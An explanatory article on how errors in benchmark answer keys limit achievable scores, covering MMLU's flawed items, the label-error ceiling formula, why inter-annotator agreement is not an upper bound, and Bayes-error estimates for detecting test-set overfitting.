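# What Scores Above a Benchmark's Label Accuracy Reveal About a Model

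## How a benchmark score depends on its answer key

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that evaluators use to measure what an AI model can do. Most benchmarks come with an answer key, which lists the answer that counts as correct for each item. Researchers also call these answers gold labels or ground truth. The evaluator runs the model on all the items, compares its answers with the key and reports the share that match. This share is the model's accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines accuracy as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items.

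In that definition, "correct" means matching the key, because the program that grades the answers has nothing else to compare them with. If the key lists B and the true answer is C, a model gets the point for answering B but not for answering C. The score therefore measures correctness only where the key is right. NIST separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and offers methods for estimating the uncertainty in both, but these methods do not correct errors in the key because both figures are based on the same comparison with it.

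MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the benchmark that comes up most often on this topic. Its released version has 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) explains that students gathered the questions by hand from freely available online sources. In the original set-up, the model reads a question with its options and assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the evaluator takes the most likely letter as the model's answer. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

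Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated that human experts would score about 89.8% on MMLU. They used 95th-percentile scores from the underlying exams where these were available and made an educated guess for the rest. No group of experts took MMLU and was graded against its key. A model that scores 92% has therefore exceeded only an estimate of expert performance, and the comparison doesn't show whether the experts or the key would be right where they differ.

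### The key is somebody's work

An answer key depends on choices made by the people who create it. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) measured how much those choices matter. Its benchmark tests whether systems can find every piece of personal information in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators (people who supply or check labels) independently marked nearly every text, and a production pipeline turned their work into the official key. An expert later marked a sample from scratch. The researchers scored each annotator's markings as if they were a system's output, first against the official key and then against the expert's. The metric was F1, which combines the share of marked passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that were marked.

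Annotator A scored 91.62 against the official key and 86.67 against the expert's, while annotator B scored 88.79 and 86.79. A's lead of almost three points disappeared when the same outputs were scored against the expert's key. Where the two annotators disagreed and no third person intervened, an undocumented default in the pipeline had kept A's version 98.7% of the time, so the official key was partly a copy of A's output. The size of this effect for AI models is unknown because these outputs came from humans, but any system that shared A's conventions would have gained in the same way.

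### Five kinds of flawed item

A wrong answer in the key is only one way a benchmark item can be flawed. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the flaws found in MMLU into five kinds and estimates that they affect 6.49% of its questions. The annotators checked the question first, then the options, then the key.

An unclear question lacks something the reader needs. One econometrics item begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16", but there is no equation 16. Unclear options usually result from copying errors. In one astronomy item, 10 to the power of 16 became 1016. Some items have no correct option. Several chemistry questions originally had five options, and whoever cut them to four removed the correct one. Other items have several correct options. In one formal-logic question, the key lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, though the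 two are equivalent. The last kind of error is a wrong label, where the question is sound and the right answer is among the options, but the key lists a different one. For example, two of the high-school statistics answers changed between the source website and MMLU.

"Flawed item" here covers all five kinds, and "wrong label" covers only the last. The kinds affect a model's score differently. If two options are correct, a model can choose a correct one and still lose the point, or win it by luck. If the question is unclear, there may be no fact about which answer is right. Only a wrong label allows a clean test, because a correct answer then cannot match the key.

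### Four cases for one item

Take an item with one true answer among its options. The model is right or wrong, and so is the key.

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Point, deserved | No point, though the answer is true |
| Model wrong | No point, deserved | Point if the model gives the key's wrong answer; otherwise no point |

Two of these outcomes push the score away from the truth. When the model is right and the key wrong, the score falls below the model's real accuracy. When both are wrong in the same way, it rises above. Everything else cancels, which leaves a simple identity:

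score − real accuracy = (share of items where model and key give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the key wrong)

Wrong labels can make a benchmark rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong labels, and two models each answer 900 of the 950 correctly labeled items correctly. On the other 50, the first model gives the true answer 30 times, the key's wrong answer 10 times and another wrong answer 10 times. It scores 91.0%, but its true accuracy is 93.0%. The second model gives the true answer 5 times, the key's wrong answer 40 times and another wrong answer 5 times. It scores 94.0%, but its true accuracy is 90.5%.

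The match rate on wrong labels is the share of wrongly labelled items on which a model gives the key's wrong answer. It is 20% for the first model and 80% for the second.

Real benchmarks show both effects at once. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) re-scored 103 image classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs chosen because an earlier model kept failing on them. The new key accepted only the objects that human annotators had found in each picture. The best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It gained roughly nine points because 26% of the answers previously marked wrong were now counted as correct. It lost roughly eight because 13% of the answers previously marked correct had named objects that were not in the picture.

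### Why a score might be surprisingly high

A model may match an answer key more often than expected given the key's errors. There are at least five possible explanations, and they would lead to very different conclusions about the model.

A score above a benchmark's label accuracy usually raises suspicion of memorisation, in which the model reproduces a stored answer to a particular item instead of working it out. Memorisation requires contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in the training data. Contamination does not guarantee memorisation, because a model can meet an item in training and retain nothing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that systems trained on a benchmark's contents, or even its format, may score higher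 than they would on unseen material.

A model can match the key on a flawed item without having memorised it. Gema and colleagues found that in MMLU's professional law and formal logic subjects, models did about as well on flawed items as on sound ones, or better. They suggested memorisation, reasoning that a model should otherwise be unable to match the key on flawed items. But by their own count, 11 of the 18 flawed law items in their sample and 9 of the 13 flawed logic items have several correct options, and a model that knows the subject will match the key on many of these. Only three of the 31 flawed items carry a wrong label, too few to support much of a conclusion.

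A model may instead have learned the annotators' labelling habits, which it can apply to items it has never seen. In the personal-information benchmark, annotators mostly agreed about what counted as personal but differed over where a passage begins and ends, such as whether "Dr" is part of a name or a country code is part of a phone number. A model that learns these habits scores higher on every new text from the same source. A search for leaked questions would not detect this, because the model has not memorised any items.

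The flattering explanation is superior judgement, meaning that where the model and the key differ, the model is right more often. This can happen, but the four cases limit what it can explain. The model loses a point whenever it gives the right answer to a wrongly labelled item, so good judgement cannot raise its score above the share of items that are labelled correctly.

A model and an answer key may also share a mistake because both got it from the same source. Gema and colleagues traced most of MMLU's faulty formal-logic questions to a publisher's website and ruled out bad copying as the cause, so the errors were probably already on the site. A model trained on that site could repeat them even if MMLU was not in its training data. Errors also carry over from one benchmark to another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found reasoning errors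 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, unchanged in later benchmarks built from it.

Models often give the same answer when they disagree with a key. In an audit of MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models both missed the key's answer, they chose the same alternative in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% after the items were shuffled so that they were no longer paired. A common source or a tempting wrong option could explain this. Both models may also have chosen the true answer in some of these cases, since "missed" here means only that an answer differs from the key.

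The other neglected possibility is that the model guesses what the question writer intended, as good exam candidates often do. One accounting item in MMLU gives $242,000 as the answer when the calculation gives $241,843. No option is strictly right, so a sensible candidate picks the nearest. Some abstract-algebra answers depend on an older definition of a ring that does not require a multiplicative identity, although modern textbooks usually require one. A model that recognises the style of the question and adopts the older definition matches the key. Whether that deserves credit depends on what the evaluator wanted to measure, because recognising the writer's intent is a real skill but a different one from algebra.

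A high match rate on wrong labels can be consistent with more than one of these explanations. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model that grades other models' responses, matched the key on 78% of the items they had detected as mislabelled, compared with 38% for comparable models. They suggested two possible causes: its very large training set of public preference data might have accidentally included benchmark material, or its developers might have tuned their data and model choices towards the benchmark. They concluded that the two causes cannot be distinguished from the model's answers alone.

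### Agreement between annotators, and two things called a ceiling

Since nobody can consult the truth directly, benchmark builders often report how well their annotators agree. Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators who work independently give the same label. The raw percentage flatters them when one label is very common, because two people who both say "fine" nine times in ten will agree on about 82% of items by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

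kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The correction for chance can be large. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a raw agreement of 94% and a kappa of 0.68 in an audit of answer keys for cybersecurity tests, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 81% of the items. Kappa also requires a fixed set of items to compare. Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not compute it because their annotators could start and end a passage anywhere, so the number of chances to agree was undefined.

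An answer key can be wrong even when its annotators agree, for example because they all consulted the same faulty textbook. It can also be right despite low agreement, since a careful reviewer may settle every dispute correctly.

This is why people's use of "ceiling" for two different limits causes trouble. The label-error ceiling is the highest expected score for a model that always answers correctly and has no knowledge of the key. It depends on how many of the key's entries are wrong. A model that clearly exceeds it must have matched wrong labels, by memory, habit or one of the other routes, because correct answers cannot earn those points.

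The second so-called ceiling is the level of agreement between annotators, on the theory that no model can exceed it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues reject the idea that their own agreement figures are a ceiling, because one inconsistent annotator can lower agreement without limiting what a careful system achieves. A model that scores above this level has matched the answer key more closely than one annotator matched another. It could do that even on a benchmark with no wrong labels, by being more careful than the annotators were.

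## The highest score a flawed answer key allows

The label-error ceiling follows from a short calculation. Take a benchmark on which every question is clear and has exactly one true answer among its options, so that wrong labels are the only flaw. Four quantities describe a model's result:

- S is the model's score.
- e is the share of items with a wrong label.
- a is the model's accuracy on the sound items.
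- m is the match rate on wrong labels.

Sound items make up a share 1 − e of the benchmark, and the model earns a point on a fraction a of them. Wrongly labelled items make up the remaining share e. There the model earns a point only by giving the key's wrong answer, which it does on a fraction m. The score is the sum of the two parts:

S = (1 − e)a + em

A model that always answers correctly has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e, the label-error ceiling. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the ceiling is 95%.

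Now suppose a model scores 97% on this benchmark. Its score alone doesn't reveal a or m, but solving the equation for m gives

m = (S − (1 − e)a) / e

The right-hand side is smallest when a is largest, and a cannot exceed 1. That puts a lower bound on the match rate:

m ≥ (S − (1 − e)) / e

If a model scores 97% (S) on a 1,000-item benchmark in which 5% of the labels are wrong (e), it has 970 points. The 950 correctly labeled items can contribute at most 950 of these, so at least 20 must come from the 50 mislabeled items. The model therefore matches the wrong label on at least 40% of those 50 (m ≥ 0.02 / 0.05).

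Few models are perfect on the correctly labeled items, and for each mistake there, a model must match one more wrong label to reach the same score. A model with 98% accuracy on those items gets 931 points from them. To score 97% overall, it needs 39 more points, so it must match 78% of the wrong labels. At about 96.8% accuracy it would have to match all 50, and below that it can't reach 97%.

The bound says nothing about how the model came to match those labels.

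### Why superior judgement cannot exceed the ceiling

A correct answer to a wrongly labelled item never earns a point, so better judgement can raise a model's score only on the correctly labelled items. Once the model's accuracy on those items, a, reaches 1, better judgement can't raise the score further. The score is then 1 − e, where e is the share of items with wrong labels, if the model matches none of those labels.

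Being more accurate than the annotators can't raise a model's score above the share of labels that are correct. Any excess must come from matching wrong labels, unless that share was underestimated, either through sampling error or because auditors marked correct labels as wrong.

A high score also limits how often the model can have corrected the key. Let r be the share of wrongly labelled items on which the model gives the true answer. Each of these answers costs it a point, and the model lost only a share 1 − S of all the points, so

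r ≤ (1 − S) / e

In the example, the model lost 30 points out of 1,000, so it gave the true answer on at most 30 of the 50 wrongly labelled items, or 60%. If it also made mistakes on 19 of the 950 sound items (98% accuracy on those items), at most 11 of the lost points came from true answers to wrongly labelled items, and r is at most 22%.

A model that scores above the ceiling can still have superior judgement. Suppose it gets all 950 correctly labelled items right, gives the true answer on 30 of the 50 wrongly labelled ones and repeats the key's error on the other 20, for a score of 97%. Its judgement is superior because it is right on all 30 items where it differs from the key. But those 30 answers added nothing to its score, and it would have scored 95% if it had also been right about the other 20.

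### MMLU's ceiling is not 93.5%

In their audit, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed. An honest model can still score above 93.5%, because a model that answers as well as possible is certain to lose the point only on the flawed questions whose labels are wrong. If a question has two correct options, for example, a model that picks either one has about an even chance of matching the key.

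The equation for the ceiling needs a separate match rate for each kind of item. This is the rate at which a well-informed model with no knowledge of the key would match the key's answers. The ceiling is the sum of each kind's share multiplied by its match rate. The shares below come from the audit, and the match rates are assumptions.

| Kind of item | Share of MMLU | Assumed match rate | Contribution to the score |
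|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 93.51% | 100% | 93.51 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 50% | 0.77 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 25% | 0.16 |
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 25–100% | 0.62–2.47 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 25–100% | 0.11–0.44 |
| Wrong label | 1.42% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 95.2–97.3 |

Blind guessing among four options matches the key 25% of the time. That is a reasonable default for questions with no correct option, though a model that picks the nearest option may match more often. Unclear wording gets a wide range of match rates because it covers very different cases. Some questions omit information that anyone would need to answer them. Others are clumsy, but a competent reader can tell what the writer meant and will nearly always choose the keyed answer.

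The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 95.2% and 97.3%, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about how readable the unclear questions are. A firmer limit, which needs no assumptions about those questions, is 98.6%, the score of a model that matched the key on every item except those with wrong labels. Only a score above 98.6% would prove that a model had matched some wrong labels. A score between 97.3% and 98.6% would suggest that the model was unusually good at guessing which answer the question writer had in mind, or that it knew some of the answers in advance.

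*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced PubHealthBench, a set of 8,090 seven-option questions that a language model wrote from UK government health guidance. Human experts reviewed 800 of them and judged about 5.5% to be ambiguous or invalid. The paper puts the highest achievable score at about 97% rather than 94.5%, because most of the bad questions had a second option about as good as the keyed one, and a model choosing between the two would match the key half the time.

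The tested models matched the key on 60% of the invalid questions on average, while a blind guess among seven options would match 14%. The researchers had generated the questions themselves and were confident that none had been in any model's training data. Models can evidently match the key on many unseen flawed items, provided the flaw is ambiguity and not a wrong label.

The ceiling can also differ greatly between subjects in the same benchmark. Of 100 virology questions in MMLU, the auditors found that 43 were sound, 33 had wrong labels, 16 had unclear wording, 4 had several correct options and 4 had no correct option. Under the same assumptions, the virology ceiling is between 50% and 62%. A model that never matches a wrong label can score at most 67%.

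In Gema and colleagues' comparison, no model scored above 60% on virology. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models at the top, got 91% of the sound items right. On a hundred items like those in the sample, it would earn about 39 points from the sound items and would need the other 21 from the 57 flawed ones. That is not necessarily suspicious, because 24 of the flawed items do not have a wrong label. The model could have earned all 21 points from those, although it would have needed a good deal of luck or a good sense of what the writers intended.

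### Published MMLU scores

Published scores give little reason to think that any model has passed these figures. The highest MMLU score in OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public table of results with the code that produced them, is 93.3%, for the company's o3 model at its highest reasoning setting. That is almost two points below the lowest estimate of the ceiling and slightly below the mistaken figure of 93.5%. OpenAI stopped adding new models to the table in July 2025, so it leaves out the much stronger models released since. LLM Stats, a site that collects scores from elsewhere, covered 100 models in June 2026, and the model in fifth place scored 90.6%.

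One published figure is higher, but it is weak evidence that any model has scored that well. LLM Reference's *Benchmark Leaderboard* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98%, but cites a third-party website rather than Google. LLM Reference's *MMLU* page lists no evaluator or test software for its top entry, and its text puts the top models at 86–90%.

Even if the figure is right, a model that scored 98% on MMLU by answering every sound item correctly would still need 4.49 points from the flawed items, so it would have to match the key on 69% of them. That is more than the ceiling calculation allows for. But the model could in principle reach 98% without matching any wrong labels, if it matched the key on 89% of the other flawed items. The score would therefore be a good reason to examine the model's answers, but it would not prove that the model had reproduced the key's errors.

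Differences in how people run the test also matter when the margins are this small. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, reran 25 models with standardised prompts and got scores up to five points away from those the developers had reported. GPT-4 fell from 86.4% to 82.4%, and Claude 2.1 from 78.5% to 73.5%. They also noted that Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with the usual one. A better prompt can bring a model closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. Because the testing method can shift a score by several points, a claim to have passed the ceiling by a point or two needs a documented test on the full set of questions.

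### How errors in the audit move the ceiling

So far e has been a known number. In practice auditors usually check a sample, and their estimate of e has a margin of error. For a simple random sample of n items, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n)

If auditors check 1,000 items and find 50 wrong labels, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the label error rate e could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%. For a model that scores 97%, the lower bound on m, the share of wrong labels it matched, is 17% if e is 3.6% and 53% if e is 6.4%. If auditors check only 200 items and find 10 wrong labels, the range for e is about 2% to 8%. At 2%, a model could score up to 98% without matching any wrong labels, so a score of 97% wouldn't show that it had matched any.

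The same problem arises when the evaluator runs the model on only part of a benchmark. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 items will contain 10 wrong labels on average, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. A model that always answers correctly could score anywhere from 92% to 98%, depending on the sample.

Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects and weighted the results by subject size. They gave no margins of error for the totals, but their counts imply 95% margins of about 0.3 points for the share of wrong labels (1.42%) and 0.9 points for the share of flawed items (6.49%). These margins are slightly too small because the calculation assumes that a subject with no flaws in its sample has none at all. The lowest estimate of the ceiling, 95.2%, has a margin of about 0.6 points.

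Much of this uncertainty comes from professional law, which has 1,534 questions, or 11% of the benchmark. Eleven of the 100 law questions in the sample had several correct options, and those eleven account for more than three-quarters of the estimated total of such questions in MMLU. Checking a few hundred more law questions would improve the estimate more than the same effort on any other subject.

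Checking more items reduces sampling error, but not the error from auditors' mistaken verdicts. If auditors report 50 wrong labels in 1,000 items but 20 of those labels are actually right, the true value of e is 3%, and a model that answers everything correctly scores 97%. Putting e = 5% into the formula would imply that this model matched at least 40% of the wrong labels, when it matched none. The score alone does not show whether a model repeated 20 labeling errors or was right to disagree with the auditors on 20 items.

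The opposite mistake is less of a problem for this argument. If auditors miss some wrong labels, their estimate of the ceiling is too high, so any score above it is also above the true ceiling.

An auditor can mistake a correct label for an error, as happened in a small speech data set. Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, wanted to train a system to detect whether a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished talking. An AI model supplied the labels, and a human listener judged 197 clips to check them. The listener initially misjudged three clips. All seven AI models under comparison contradicted those verdicts, and a second hearing showed that the models were right. After the three verdicts were corrected, the labels agreed with the listener on 97.5% of the clips, leaving five disagreements. Without the corrections, there would have been eight.

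Santhoshkumar put the resulting ceiling at 97.1% and noted that accuracy much above it "would mean agreeing with labeller error", but warned against treating the figure as a hard limit because it rests on one listener and 197 clips. Sampling error alone is about two percentage points in either direction. The paper's best model scored 86.13%, well below the ceiling even allowing for that error.

If auditors mistakenly judged some MMLU labels to be wrong, correcting those mistakes would not move the firmer limit of 98.6% very far. Virology has only about 1% of the questions but more than a quarter of the estimated wrong labels, and the auditors agreed much less there (kappa of 0.67) than in formal logic (0.96). Even if every virology label they judged wrong were correct, the limit would rise only to about 99.0%.

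Ceilings that researchers derive from disagreement among annotators are even less reliable. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), the choice of estimator alone changed whether models appeared to have reached the ceiling.

### A false ceiling on GSM8K

The worst errors come from using a number that isn't a label error rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an invalid-question rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If 42% of the labels were wrong, the ceiling would be 58%. But *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports scores of 97.0% on GSM8K for two of Anthropic's Claude models. By the formula, each model would have to give the key's wrong answer on at least 93% of the mislabelled problems. That much agreement would be very surprising, because the models have to work out numerical answers rather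 than choose from options.

The 42% comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a statistical method for finding bad questions. The method looks for odd patterns of right and wrong answers across many models, such as strong models missing a question that weak models get right. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and confirmed that 21 of the 50 from GSM8K, or 42%, were invalid. This figure measures how well the method picks out bad questions. It doesn't estimate the share of bad questions in GSM8K, because the 50 were chosen for looking suspicious.

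Truong and colleagues cite a figure of about 5% invalid questions for the whole benchmark. With a score of 97%, that gives a lower bound of 40%, the same as in the invented example. But they count questions with ambiguous wording or grading problems as invalid, as well as those with wrong answers in the key, so the bound applies to all of these together. A model could reach 40% by reading ambiguous problems the way their writers intended. The bound is also sensitive to the share of invalid questions. In the part of GSM8K that they used to test their method, 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) were invalid. If that rate held for the whole benchmark, the two Claude models would have matched the key on at least 66% of the invalid questions.

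### Matching wrong labels below the ceiling

A model that scores below the ceiling may still have matched some wrong labels. When S is at or below 1 − e, the lower bound on m is zero or negative, so it excludes no possible value of m.

Two models can have the same score below the ceiling even if one repeats most of the answer key's errors and the other repeats none. On a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, the ceiling is 95%. If Model A gets 94% of the correctly labeled items right and matches 80% of the wrong labels, it scores 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 93.3%. If Model B gets 98.2% of the correctly labeled items right and matches none of the wrong labels, it scores 0.95 × 0.982, which is also 93.3%.

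The same is true of o3's 93.3% on MMLU. If the model matched none of the roughly 200 wrong labels in the key, it must have matched the key on 94.6% of the correctly labeled items. If it matched all of the wrong labels, it needed only 93.2% on the correctly labeled items. Those two accuracies are so close that the overall score isn't enough to distinguish the cases. Finding out which is nearer the truth requires identifying the wrong labels and checking the model's answers to those items.

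## Why agreement between annotators is not an upper limit

Calculating the label-error ceiling requires finding out how many labels are wrong. Agreement between annotators is easier to measure, and many researchers use it as the limit instead. They claim that a model cannot agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a paper on whether annotators repeat their own earlier labels, observes that agreement "frequently serves as an upper bound for model performance".

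The belief that agreement between annotators is an upper limit has led people to spend money and effort on new annotations. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give the example of SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings. Its makers collected new annotations partly because models had reached the agreement level on older data sets, and they took this to mean that those data sets could no longer show improvement.

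### Two annotators and a perfect model

Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Each annotator is right 90% of the time, so a model that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time. The annotators agree with each other only 82% of the time, eight points less, because a mistake by either of them can cause a disagreement.

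A model only has to be slightly more accurate than the annotators to agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. Suppose there are two possible labels, each annotator is right 90% of the time, and the annotators' and model's mistakes are all independent. Two annotators then agree 82% of the time. A model with accuracy a agrees with each annotator 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) of the time, which is more than 82% whenever a is more than 90%.

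A model's average agreement with two annotators can be higher than their agreement with each other, A, but it can't exceed (1 + A) / 2, because the model can match only one of them when they disagree. Here that limit is 91%. The perfect model scores 90% because both annotators are wrong on 1% of the items, and only a model that repeats those shared mistakes can reach 91%.

Most answer keys combine several people's labels, which widens the gap between annotator agreement and the label-error ceiling. Suppose three annotators vote on two-choice items, and each is independently right 90% of the time. The majority is then right 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time, which is the label-error ceiling, although any two of the annotators agree on only 82% of the items.

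### Real systems above the agreement level

Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017). They searched the literature on language processing and hired a professional search service to do the same. Both searches found papers, some by prominent researchers, that stated the limit as fact, but none cited a source for it.

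The search service also looked for counterexamples in around 100 papers and found six that described 20 systems scoring above the agreement between annotators. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting heart attacks from health records, and judging whether people in recordings of real trials were lying. For these 20 systems, median agreement was 0.75 and median performance was 0.836. In one competition on clinical timelines, a few systems even exceeded the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

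One sound counterexample refutes a strict limit, but some of these comparisons are loose. Most compare a system's F1 score with an agreement figure that may be a kappa, and kappa subtracts chance agreement while F1 does not. In the example above, 82% agreement is a kappa of only 0.64 if yes and no are equally common. Boguslav and Cohen justify the comparison by noting that the two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark passages in a long text. That reasoning doesn't apply to a task with two or three fixed categories. The lie-detection system is a safer counterexample because it beat the annotators' raw agreement as well as their kappa.

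They also argued that the 20 results were not noise, because agreement and performance were strongly correlated (0.81). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting only pairs in which one number is larger can itself create a correlation. Drawing pairs of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping only those in which the second is larger gives a correlation of 0.5.

### Simulated annotators

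Richie and colleagues avoided these problems by simulating the annotators and using the same measure throughout. In their first experiment, each item was a single number x, and each annotator said yes with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x). An item at zero had a 50% chance of a yes, and larger numbers made a yes more likely. Both annotators labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of the 1,000 training items. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, on the training labels.

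Over 100 runs, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators. The annotators answered partly at random, while the model always gave the more probable answer. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the result also applies to one person who labels everything twice. An annotator's consistency with their own earlier labels is therefore not an upper limit either.

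The second experiment varied four conditions:

- how far apart the annotators' thresholds for saying yes were
- how consistently each annotator applied their own rule
- how much the annotators relied on a second piece of information that the model never saw
- whether the model always gave its more probable answer or picked at random according to its probabilities.

This made 54 combinations, each run 400 times. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of them. In the other eight, it lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of those it also answered at random.

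Larger differences between the annotators' thresholds increased the model's lead. If one annotator says yes too readily and the other too reluctantly, a model trained on both learns a threshold in between, which is closer to each annotator's threshold than those two are to each other. The model was also ahead under fairly realistic conditions, with a kappa of 0.61, a small difference in thresholds and a small amount of missing information.

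These simulations have no true answers apart from the annotators' tendencies, so they show that a model can agree with people more than people agree with each other, but not that it is right more often. They also help explain why the claim that agreement is an upper limit has lasted. In the first experiment, runs with higher agreement between annotators also tended to have higher model scores (a correlation of 0.48), and most older models missed so much of the information annotators used that they scored below the agreement between annotators. A researcher who saw both patterns could easily conclude that agreement was limiting the models' scores.

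### Comparing accuracy without the true answers

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) tried to show from imperfect labels alone that a model is "superhuman", meaning more accurate than the average annotator. Their method puts an upper bound on the annotators' accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, and the model is more accurate if its lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound.

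The upper bound starts from the fact that two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. Let their accuracies be p₁ and p₂. Assume that when one annotator is right, the other is no less likely to be right than usual. Then both are right at least p₁p₂ of the time, so their agreement is at least p₁p₂. Averaging over every pair, including each annotator paired with themselves, gives

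average annotator accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

For the two annotators who agree 82% of the time, the self-pairs count as 100%, so the average is 91% and the bound is 95.4%. Xu and colleagues prefer a version that leaves out the self-pairs, which gives √0.82, or 90.6%, close to the true 90%.

However, the tighter version is an approximation that can fail when there are few annotators. If, on yes-or-no questions, one annotator is always right and the other is right half the time, they agree 50% of the time. The tighter version then puts their average accuracy at no more than 71%, but their actual average is 75%.

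The lower bound on the model's real accuracy is its score against a reference, usually the majority vote. This bound is valid only if, on the items where the reference is wrong, the model gives the true answer at least as often as it gives the reference's wrong answer. In the notation of the ceiling calculation, the condition is r ≥ m. The score minus the model's real accuracy is e(m − r), so when the condition holds, the score is no higher than the real accuracy.

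Xu and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with known answers. Ten annotators picked the most common colour in each of 100 generated images and the most common shape in each of another 100. The annotators averaged 84% accuracy on colours and 54% on shapes. Both bounds held. The better of two object-detection models passed the annotators' upper bound once the reference combined more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes.

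The condition on shared errors also held, but this was an easy test of it because the detectors were trained on computer-generated images and had little opportunity to learn the annotators' mistakes. Language models have more opportunity, because they usually train on labels from the same sort of people who labelled the test.

The paper's main results come from such models. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the tighter but approximate bound put the average annotator's accuracy at no more than 87.9%. A model called SemBERT scored 91.9%, and the paper reports 99.99% confidence that it was more accurate than the average annotator. That confidence accounts for sampling error but assumes the approximate bound holds. With the guaranteed bound of 90.4%, the same formula gives roughly 70%. On a two-way sentiment test, switching to the guaranteed bound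 lowers the confidence for a model called StructBERT from 62% to zero.

Neither figure accounts for the possibility that the model learned the annotators' errors. Suppose 10% of SNLI's labels are wrong, and on those items SemBERT gives the labeled answer 60% of the time and the true answer 30% of the time. Its score would then overstate its accuracy by three points, and its real accuracy would be 88.9%, below the guaranteed bound.

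### Bayes error

Sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information to settle the label. If 80% of people call a blurred photograph a cat and 20% call it a dog, a classifier that says "cat" will disagree with a randomly chosen person 20% of the time, and one that says "dog" will do worse. Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach under this kind of uncertainty. For two classes it is the average, over all inputs, of the less likely label's probability:

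Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, estimate the Bayes error directly from soft labels, which record the probability of each label instead of a single choice. In practice, a soft label is often the share of annotators who chose each option. If the leading labels of three pictures had 100%, 90% and 60% support, the pictures would contribute errors of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, which average to an estimated Bayes error of 16.7%. The calculation doesn't require the pictures or a trained model.

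They proposed using the estimate to detect overfitting to a test set, meaning that a model fits the particular test items and will do worse on new ones. A model whose error is below the estimated minimum may have been trained on the test set.

Ishida and colleagues' own experiment produced a false alarm. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with soft labels from about 50 people per image, and divided its ten classes into two groups in four different ways. The error of a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, was below the estimated minimum in all four. They first suspected overfitting and tested the model on new photographs. Its error was much higher there but still below the supposed minimum.

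The better explanation was a mismatch between the two sets of labels. The original labels began as search terms for full-sized pictures, while the people who supplied the soft labels saw only shrunken versions and were less certain. When the researchers scored the model against labels drawn from those people, its error was at or slightly above the estimated minimum.

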